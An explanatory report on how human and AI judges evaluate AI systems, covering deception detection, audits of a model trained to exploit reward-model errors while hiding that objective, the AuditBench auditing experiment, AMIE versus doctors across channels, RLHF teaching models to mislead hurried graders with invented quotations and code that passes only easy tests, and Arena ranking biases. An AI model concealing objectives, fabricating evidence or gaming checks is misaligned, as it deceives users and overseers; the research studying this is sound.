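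Bond and DePaulo offer a related explanation for the poor results with silent video. People imagine a liar as someone tormented by guilt, who fidgets and avoids eye contact. Without sound, judges have little to go on except this inaccurate stereotype. Judges were also less inclined to believe people in silent video than in video with sound. Silent video removes better evidence and leaves a cue that people misinterpret, much as Turing-test judges may misread spelling mistakes.

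Talking to the speaker also made little difference. Across 11 studies, people who questioned or conversed with a speaker were not significantly more accurate than third parties who only observed. Some earlier familiarity with the speaker's manner raised accuracy from 52% to 56%.

Because judges tend to believe statements, their verdict of "honest" is less informative than it feels. When half the statements were lies, 54% of those the judges accepted were true, only four percentage points above the base rate. If 90% of statements were true, the same judges' acceptance would raise the chance that a statement was true to only 91%. They would be right to trust most of what they accepted, but almost entirely because most people around them were honest.

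People may not become more suspicious when deception is common if nobody tells them when they are wrong. In Groh and colleagues' later experiment, participants' detection rate for fake speeches was 6 percentage points lower when four-fifths of the speeches were fake than when one-fifth were, and their acceptance rate for real speeches was 7 points higher. The researchers suggest that people did not expect so many fakes, so they hesitated to say "fake" so often.

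### A language model with a hidden objective

An AI model's answers can also mislead people about what it learned to do in training. In 2025, Anthropic held an *auditing game*, in which four teams investigated a model that researchers had given a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the game and reports on a new version of the model that anyone can study.

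The objective exploits a weakness in a common training method. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model makes systematic mistakes, so a high score doesn't always mean a good answer. Anthropic's model had learned to exploit these mistakes while concealing this.

The game helped researchers develop methods that they later used in audits of real products, but four teams are too few to measure the value of any particular kind of access. If a team with more to examine does better, its members may be more skilled or luckier in where they look first. Repeating the game with the same people doesn't help, because they already know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges similar limits in another game. With ten models and one investigating team, its researchers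 could learn which methods seemed promising but could not estimate how often an audit would succeed.

For the open replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. One claimed that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these mistakes and not to reveal this objective. The model also exploited five mistakes that the researchers had left out of the further training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as a set of habits.

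A user could see the effects of this objective in an ordinary chat without being able to explain them. In one example, the model explained photosynthesis, restated a percentage as odds and recommended some documentaries. When the user asked about these oddities, an earlier version of the model attributed them to the reward model's mistakes, while the final version described them as helpful. The final version almost never admitted to the objective under automated questioning.

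By looking inside the model, the researchers found a lead that they had not found through chat. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features. One feature was active when the model gave unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also when it processed the invented documents. This feature linked behaviours that would look like unrelated quirks in a transcript.

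The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, which made the connection between the two much easier to recognise. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might have dismissed it as irrelevant. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run another game with human teams, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

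### Comparing levels of access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, compared what an auditor can learn with different tools, but the auditor was an AI agent. The researchers created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times under each condition. It ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

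| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of tests by another AI agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best tool for drawing out varied text | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool used a second model to write many different openings, had the model under investigation continue each one, and gave the agent all the results. It gave no access to the model's internal activity. Tools that gave this access helped with some kinds of model, but none did as well overall as the best text-only tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any kind of model.

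More material could make the agent less successful. Summaries from another agent helped it recognise a tendency to defer to users, which it found in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. But the summaries distracted it from a hidden concern with animal welfare, which it found in 37 attempts, down from 60 using chat alone. The researchers found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess.

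Human auditors might use the same tools better than AI auditors do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that people were still the best at detection in late 2025, when AI auditors had severe limitations. The ranking of tools in *AuditBench* also depends on how the researchers trained the models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, but it lost most of its advantage on the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations.

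Every model in the experiment had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. But we can roughly estimate how likely a model that passes an audit is to be sound, if we assume that half of all models have a hidden behaviour and that the auditor never makes a false accusation. If the auditor detects 35.5% of hidden behaviours, as the agent did through chat, a model that passes has a 61% chance of being sound. With the best tool's detection rate of 58%, the chance rises to 70%.

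## Doctors and a medical AI compared through text chat

Google compared its medical AI system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with primary care doctors in text chats with patients. AMIE did better on nearly every measure, but having to type may have hidden some of the doctors' strengths. In later experiments, doctors spoke to patients, watched them on video or saw them in a clinic, which gives some idea of how much of AMIE's lead came from the text channel.

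### The text consultations

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) modelled the experiment in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* on a standard practical examination for medical students, in which actors play patients and examiners score the consultation. They used 159 cases from Canada, India and the United Kingdom, each with a known correct diagnosis. For each case, an actor chatted by text with AMIE, a medical AI, and with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and for up to 20 minutes each. Nobody told the actors which was which.

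After each chat, AMIE or the doctor listed three to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first, and proposed a plan. Three specialists then rated the conversation, diagnoses and plan without being told whether they came from AMIE or a doctor, and the actor rated the conversation. AMIE scored significantly higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and on 25 of the actors' 26. The specialists' ratings showed no significant difference in whether AMIE and the doctors made things up or correctly judged which patients needed a video or in-person visit.

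Tu and colleagues warn that doctors are not used to holding consultations by live text chat. Doctors more often write to patients about things like repeat prescriptions and test results. The doctors in the study had two practice sessions, while Google had trained AMIE partly on thousands of simulated text consultations in which it played both doctor and patient.

### What typing could distort

Most of the measures concerned empathy and communication, which the channel could easily distort. In a text chat, a doctor can't reassure a patient through tone of voice or facial expression, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been unfair to the doctors. Doctors also had to type under time pressure, while AMIE could produce a long reply almost at once. The researchers delayed AMIE's messages to disguise this.

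AMIE's replies were longer and better structured than the doctors'. Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made AMIE seem to have spent more time on them, and patients tend to be more satisfied when doctors spend longer with them. A terse reply could lower a doctor's scores for politeness, empathy and explanation all at once, so AMIE's lead on 25 measures is much weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be.

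These effects matter less for diagnosis. To find out whether AMIE was better at collecting information or at interpreting it, Tu and colleagues gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations. AMIE diagnosed about as accurately from these transcripts as from its own, and more accurately than the doctors had. The doctors had evidently asked good enough questions, and they could reread the transcript when listing possible diagnoses, so slow typing does not easily explain their less accurate diagnoses.

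This result has two weaknesses. A program marked the diagnoses in this test, and by its marking AMIE's lead over the doctors was significant only when at least the first four diagnoses on each list counted. When specialists marked the diagnoses, the lead was significant even when only the first diagnosis counted. The transcripts also contained only what patients had typed, so the test shows that AMIE made better use of that information, but not whether doctors would have learned more by telephone.

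### The referees' objections

In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, one referee, Peter Szolovits, made a similar complaint. He doubted that typing in turns was a natural way for patients to communicate, and pointed out that a video call lets them show a skin lesion or a stiff joint. The researchers replied that text allowed a blinded comparison and "is what is most natural for LLMs like AMIE". In defending their choice this way, they also conceded that the channel suited only the AI.

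They had, however, reduced the disadvantage by advising the centres that prepared the cases to focus on problems a doctor could reasonably handle by text. The doctors had less need to examine patients as a result, but the study provides little evidence about patients who do need an examination.

Szolovits also thought the researchers should have asked the actors whether they had been talking to AMIE or a doctor. The researchers considered this outside the study's scope, but expected that the actors could often have told which it was. If so, the blinding was weaker than it looked, but this probably didn't raise AMIE's ratings, because people tend to rate the same text slightly lower when they think an AI wrote it.

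Another referee's main objection was that nearly all the patients were ill, whereas doctors assessing new symptoms in primary care mostly rule disease out. The researchers added ten cases, nine of them without a current disease, but this brought the number of patients without one to only 12 out of 159. Doctors who are slow to suspect disease, as they should be in an ordinary clinic, may lose points in a test like this, whether they consult by text chat or any other medium.

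The same referee noted that AMIE always listed ten diagnoses, while the doctors listed about five on average. When the researchers cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the doctor's, AMIE's lead remained significant. The referee also thought specialists were the wrong people to judge generalists. The researchers answered that specialists would be the strictest judges and had applied the same standard to AMIE and the doctors.

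### Images, repeat visits and supervision

Several later studies also used text chat. Saab and colleagues tested a version of AMIE that could interpret images. Mouseion's *Human OSCE-Style Evaluation* describes a comparison with 19 doctors on 105 cases, with consultations held by text chat with images. Images restore some of the information lost in text-only chat, but patients still have to describe most of what they feel in writing.

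*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in Nature in 2026, extended the comparison from diagnosis to treatment over several visits. According to its *Peer Review File*, the study involved 21 doctors and 100 cases. Nature Asia reports that AMIE reasoned about disease management as well as the doctors did, and that its plans were more precise and followed clinical guidelines more closely.

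AMIE and the doctors both had access to the guidelines, but AMIE could take in about 256,000 tokens of them (very roughly 190,000 words) and write a plan in about 80 seconds. No doctor can read that much during a consultation. This advantage would remain if the doctor and patient met in person, unlike an advantage in typing.

In a 2025 study by Vedadi and colleagues, AMIE questioned the patient but gave its diagnosis and plan only to a supervising doctor. It outperformed nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same arrangement. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) include this study among the text studies that may have underestimated doctors, who are more used to consulting by telephone or video.

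### The same cases by text, audio and video

Google's first live video system performed worse than experienced physicians in 120 simulated video visits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. The text studies tested a different system, AMIE, so this result does not show that AMIE's earlier lead over doctors was due to text.

Nagda and colleagues tested the effect of the channel much more directly. In a pilot with 20 cases, both AMIE and doctors consulted by text, audio and video, with a different doctor each time. The table shows the percentage of available points each earned on a checklist written for each case.

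| | Doctors, text | Doctors, audio | Doctors, video | AMIE, text | AMIE, audio | AMIE, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 57.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Observation and examination | 26.2 | 37.9 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 52.1 | 70.4 |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 75.0 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Treatment plan | 53.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Communication | 72.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
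| Overall | 55.6 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 79.7 |

AMIE led the doctors overall by 16.8 points by text, 7.0 by audio and 10.8 by video. Text therefore inflated its lead by about 10 points compared with audio and 6 compared with video. The lead shrank because the doctors gained 11 points when they could speak, while AMIE gained about one.

Speaking helped the doctors most in history-taking, where it raised their score by 20 points and almost eliminated AMIE's lead. They also wrote better treatment plans after speaking to the patient, and these scored slightly higher than AMIE's in the audio and video channels. Their score for reasoning and diagnosis changed much less, and AMIE stayed at least 10 points ahead on it in every channel. This fits the transcript test, in which AMIE's advantage came from interpreting information.

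Twenty cases are too few to measure these changes precisely. If we treat the six sets of consultations as independent, the 95% interval for the fall in AMIE's lead is about −3 to 22 points from text to audio and about −9 to 21 points from text to video. A language model from the same family as AMIE's did the grading, and its scores may have been biased toward AMIE's style. But a constant bias would raise AMIE's lead equally in all three channels, so it would not affect the differences between them.

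The doctors' communication score hardly changed, but the grader read transcripts and could not hear a reassuring tone of voice. The pilot therefore can't show whether speaking improved the doctors' rapport with patients.

### AMIE's lead over video

Nagda and colleagues' main study used 100 new cases and had 20 primary care doctors, instead of specialists, as evaluators. Ten other doctors held consultations by video, and AMIE held them by both video and text. By video, AMIE earned 83% of the checklist points and the doctors earned 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the doctors. When any of the top three diagnoses could count as correct, the figures were 98% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant.

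This study shows that AMIE could outperform doctors in a medium they knew. It can't show how much the channel mattered, because no doctors consulted by text. The doctors averaged only 4.5 years' experience after residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, so more experienced doctors might have done better.

The actors' ratings were less one-sided than in the text study. They still preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition, but their empathy ratings did not differ significantly, and they tended to prefer the doctors for building rapport. We would expect this if text had hidden the doctors' manner. But the evaluators, who watched the recordings, still rated AMIE higher for empathy (82% against 71%). Both AMIE and the actors had also changed since the first study.

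The video channel also restricted the doctors, who could see the patients but had to keep their own cameras off because AMIE had no face to show. AMIE's largest lead was in observation and examination, where it scored 74% and the doctors 47%. Doctors often relied on questions instead of guiding the patient through movements, perhaps because they were used to doing such examinations themselves in a clinic. Some of AMIE's lead may therefore still have come from the doctors' inability to examine patients in person, but they would have the same limitation in a real video appointment.

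Allowing speech also weakened the blinding, because AMIE's synthetic voice was easy to distinguish from a doctor's. If researchers let doctors work normally, patients and evaluators may be able to tell which consultations involve a machine.

### Patients in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. The patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. They then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner in person or remotely, so the channel favoured the clinicians. Eight weeks later, the researchers established the final diagnosis from the medical records, and physicians rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments.

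AMIE included the final diagnosis in its list in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

The clinicians had much more information than AMIE, which had only the text chat. They could examine patients and read their medical records. The researchers also sent them AMIE's transcript, although in 16 of 60 survey responses clinicians reported that they had no chance to read it. A clinician who can rule out a disease by examining the patient does not need to order a test for it, so the clinicians' more practical and cheaper plans are not necessarily evidence of better judgment.

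Every patient used AMIE before the appointment and there was no control group, so we can't tell whether the clinicians would have done as well without AMIE's help. Clinicians who had been able to read the transcript or summary said in more than half of their surveys that the AMIE chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

The blinding was only partly successful here too. In 84% of cases, raters guessed whether AMIE or a clinician had produced the plan, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases). The final diagnosis was also an imperfect standard, because no diagnostic test had confirmed it for 52 of the 98 patients. For many of those 52, it was the clinician's own conclusion.

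### Whether text is the right test

Tu and colleagues defend their use of text chat on the grounds that it is the most common way people use language models. If patients will type to AMIE, its performance by text is what matters to them, and testing it by video could give the wrong result. AMIE scored eight points lower by text than by video in Nagda and colleagues' main study.

This is a good reason to test AMIE by text, but not to make doctors type. Patients' alternative to a live text chat with AMIE is usually a telephone call, video appointment or clinic visit with a doctor, rather than a text chat with one. A study meant to inform patients' choice should let AMIE and the doctors each use their normal channel, as Brodeur and colleagues did.

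Such a comparison can't establish which side reasons better, because the two sides have different information. To test reasoning, researchers should give both the same evidence, as in the transcript test. Someone deciding where to get treatment may not care whether a better plan came from better reasoning or from a physical examination, but the difference matters to someone assessing the AI's ability.

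AMIE does well on both comparisons, at least with actors as patients. It diagnosed better than the doctors from the same transcripts, and in Nagda and colleagues' main study it earned 75% of the checklist points by text, while the doctors earned 68% by video. Text chat therefore exaggerated AMIE's advantage in the earlier studies, probably by several points on a scale like this one, but is unlikely to have created all of it.

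Real use would also involve real patients, many of whom find it difficult to describe their symptoms in writing. Actors can do this because they know their symptoms from a script. In simulations by Tu and colleagues, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English. Nagda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were writing to a chatbot instead of a doctor. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial that could include patients who have these difficulties. The trial would need to compare them with similar patients receiving usual care to show whether they are better off with the AI.

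## Graders with minutes to check an answer

Unlike the specialists who marked AMIE's diagnoses, people who grade a chatbot's answers often have no correct answer to compare them with, and they may have only a few minutes for each one. Developers can use these grades to build a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and the model in Anthropic's auditing game exploited a weakness in it. If hurried graders tend to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model can learn to favour it and the chatbot can learn to write it.

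In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people grade a model's outputs before and after such training to look for this effect. They mainly measured the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that graders accept as correct.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests. Graders in both tasks earned more for correct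 verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were grading.

The researchers knew whether each answer was correct. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the answer to each question, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests, because graders in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program.

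| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Grading errors, before → after | False approval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's outputs were hardly more often correct after training, so most of the increase in approval did not reflect greater accuracy. In the first setting, graders misjudged the trained model's outputs 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

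Wen and colleagues calculated false approval using only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, which kept the difficulty the same in the two conditions. About 100 of the 250 items in each setting met this criterion. They counted an output as approved only if the grader's confidence in it was above 50%, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. If one grader judged each output, the 95% interval for the rise in false approval from 41.0% to 65.1% runs from about 11 to 38 percentage points.

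Graders did not simply become more lenient. Leniency would have led them to accept more correct outputs as well, and each of those would have removed an error. For the programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first question setting, errors rose much more than approvals, which means that graders also rejected more of the correct answers. Their sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong had fallen. (This reasoning treats the model's correctness as constant, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found.)

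### How wrong answers got past the graders

Before training, the model often exposed its mistakes by defending one answer and then drifting into defending the other, or by inventing evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up quotations with economic statistics, and the grader cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

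The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so graders relied more on running tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that a grader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Four tests drawn at random from the benchmark would all have passed only about once in 200 draws, so the grader's tests must have been much easier.

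### A reward model without the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and concluded that bugs had made the training unrealistic. In the question task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not identify the correct answer and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The main model was given fewer than 500 tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as not containing enough information to answer the question.

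A model in that position can earn more reward by being more persuasive, but not by being right more often. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

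They then reran the setting that used Arena votes and gave both models the full passage. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before it answered. Training raised accuracy from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

One of Chandna and colleagues' own runs doesn't fit their explanation that the missing text entirely caused the original result. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy fell back to roughly chance, as they expected, but the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy declined, did not return. The newer model or the new prompts evidently mattered too.

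They also reran only one of the three settings and used no human graders. The best-known figures, 41.0% and 65.1%, come from a setting they did not rerun, although the reward model in that setting also had no access to the passage.

An earlier version of the critique, posted in December 2025, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They withheld the passage to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article, and they note that common training software also shortens texts. They add that they never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

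That defence is reasonable for an experiment on weak supervision, but it fits poorly with the paper, which presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline. The passage is not among the reward model's inputs listed in an appendix table, and the text never discusses the omission.

People who had the passage in front of them accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after training than before, and neither the critique nor any other work has shown that measurement to be mistaken. A model that learns to satisfy a judge that cannot see the source can therefore become better at misleading people who can see it but have little time. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or has it to this extent. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial products.

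### What the time limit contributes

Graders had three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so the 24-point rise measures a change in the model's answers, not the effect of the time limit. The starting rate of 41.0% can't be attributed to haste either, because nobody knows how many of the same wrong answers these graders would have accepted if they'd had an hour.

The people who decided the correct answers without a time limit can't serve as the comparison, because their verdicts are correct by definition in this experiment and they never had to resist a model's argument.

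The time limit probably mattered for the questions. Graders used the full three minutes both before and after training, and most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words. With more time, they could have looked up each quotation and caught the invented ones. More time might have helped less with the programs. Graders spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but made more mistakes. The model had learned to write programs that pass simple tests, so another ten minutes of such tests would have exposed few of the faulty ones.

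The time limit also played little part in teaching the model to persuade. The first reward model was trained on verdicts from an earlier experiment, whose graders had no time limit but, like the reward model, could not read the whole passage. In that setting, lack of access to the source was the restriction that shaped the training.

To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to give randomly chosen graders different time limits for the same outputs from the model before and after training. Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics did this. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people with sufficient and insufficient time, but its participants were writing essays with a language model's help, not grading its answers.

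### From votes to a ranking

Visitors to Arena type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. They can check the answers for as long as they like, but Wen and colleagues suggest that such voters may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

The site turns these votes into a ranking with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each chatbot a single number for its strength. If two chatbots have strengths a and b, the first should win a vote with probability

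1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If a and b are equally strong, a has a 50% chance of winning a vote, and that chance rises towards 100% as a's strength increases relative to b's. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so two models can be ranked through the opponents they share, even if no vote has compared them directly. The calculation resembles the one that converts d′ into a win rate in a three-party Turing test, but uses a slightly different curve. On the site's published scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

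Unlike a three-party Turing test, an Arena vote has no right answer and records only a preference. A voter may prefer an answer because it is correct, looks thorough or is pleasant to read, and the ranking combines votes cast for all of these reasons.

### Controlling for length and formatting

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate the effect of style from the strength of the models. *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measures of style to the rating formula: the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The formula estimates how much each feature attracts votes and adjusts the models' ratings accordingly.

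Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation ahead on the length measure would win about 56% of votes.

That is a small advantage in a single vote, but the leading models were close together, so the ranking changed considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same. Length was not the main influence for every model. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight.

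LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. Longer answers may also be better, for example because they explain their reasoning, in which case correcting for style also removes some real quality. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) avoids this problem by using answers with deliberately planted faults. Crowd workers, experts and language models compared the answers, and those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy doesn't help people who haven't noticed an error, and it did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations, though it did improve the language models'.

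### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site, then called LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

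Meta had partly disclosed the difference by attributing the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. But LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to change its rules.

The site's operators later extended their style analysis to emojis and tone. When Arena accounted for these, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to those in every other tone except mildly negative. A cheerful style can win comparisons even when the model knows no more than before, much as a persona made GPT-4.5 seem more human than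 real people.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between 2nd and 32nd was due to style. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models are often marginal, so a modest loss of points can lower a model's rank by many places. Ranking 32nd also does not show that the released model was weak, since Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines benchmark results instead of votes. The two lists contain different models, but the lower rank among voters may partly reflect a plainer style.

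### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena now has a rule that directly addresses the Maverick problem. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model being tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has evaluated it again.

Developers may still test several variants in private and release whichever they like. This can inflate a score even if the variants are equally good, because the one with the luckiest votes will look best. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average. Arena limits this by marking such a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. The new votes remove the effect of luck, but not any advantage the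 developer gained by choosing the variant with the most appealing manner.

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. At 1,000 votes, sampling error alone is about 20 points in either direction, so the difference between neighbouring ranks can mean very little.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists further corrections. The site discards votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and votes on conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena now adjusts for these voters' preference for the answer on the left, and for the advantage of models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to.

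All these adjustments make the ranking a better measure of what voters prefer, but none of them helps voters recognise a false answer. Identifying false answers would require checking outputs against known answers. In June 2026 Arena introduced a separate ranking for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. This ranking is based partly on user behaviour, such as whether users download the resulting file, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. An index added in October tracks unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Such records can reveal failures that a quick reading of the final answer would miss, but a download is still a kind of approval, and users may download a file without checking it.

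## Designing evaluations that rely on human judges

Evaluators should decide what claim the judgments need to support before they choose a channel. A test of whether a chatbot could deceive strangers by text message should use ordinary people and a text window. If the question is whether it can keep a company's accounts, an accountant should check the accounts and disregard how clever the chatbot seemed.

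| Channel | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes of text with untrained judges | The machine can pass for a stranger in a short chat | Whether it reasons well or could withstand a determined questioner |
| Hours of text with trained questioners | People looking for faults in its writing can't reliably find them | Whether it could pass by telephone |
| A live voice or video call | It can pass for a person on such a call | Whether it is right about anything |
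| Transcripts or single answers | Readers can't tell these texts from human ones | How it would answer the readers' own questions |
| Checked answers and finished work | It can do these tasks, and how reliably | Whether it can do other tasks |
| Logs, written reasoning and internal activity | Investigators with this access found no deception | Whether they missed some |

### Crossing channels with systems

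In many of the experiments described so far, the model, the prompt or the judges changed along with the channel, so the results have more than one possible explanation. A *crossed design* avoids this by testing every system and every human comparator in every channel, with judges assigned at random.

Testing the human comparison group in each channel is as important as testing the machine. In Google's 20-case pilot, speaking instead of typing helped the doctors much more than it helped AMIE. If Google had tested only AMIE in both channels, it would have concluded that the channel hardly mattered.

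A crossed design can reduce the number of games an evaluation needs. Suppose an evaluator tests a machine by text and by speech, each with and without a persona. Every game then provides evidence about both the medium and the persona, so studying both takes no more games than studying one. Finding out whether the persona helps more in text than in speech takes many more games, because the evaluator has to compare two differences, each with its own sampling error.

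In a two-party test, evaluators should publish the judged-human rates for people and for machines, along with d′ and a measure of response bias. The usual measure of bias, c, is the average of the two rates' z values with its sign reversed, so a negative c means judges lean towards "human". In Rathi and colleagues' second study, c was −1.04 for GPT-4o as a judge and −0.27 for the human readers, so GPT-4o leaned much further towards "human".

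In a two-party test, about half the conversations must be with human witnesses, which is no more than a three-party test requires. When judges perform near chance, the two formats need about the same number of conversations to detect a given change in d′, counting each three-party game as two conversations. Asking them how confident they are takes little extra effort and lets researchers check whether judges' impressions of humans and machines vary by the same amount, which the simple formula for d′ assumes.

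### How many games are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a machine's win rate in a three-party test differs from 50%. The evaluator uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p. The approximate number of games is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With a persona, Llama had a five-minute win rate of 56% and GPT-4.5 had one of 73%. For 56%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.417 = 1.397. Dividing by 0.06 gives 23.3, and squaring that gives about 540 games. For 73%, the same steps give about 35 games, but 40 is safer because the approximation is slightly optimistic for small samples. A study large enough for GPT-4.5 may therefore be far too small for Llama.

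| Question | Games needed |
|---|---|
| Does a 73% win rate differ from 50%? | About 40 |
| Does a 56% win rate differ from 50%? | About 540 |
| Does the win rate fall from 65% to 55% in another channel? | About 750 across both channels |
| Is a persona's effect 10 points larger in one channel than in another? | About 3,000 across four conditions |
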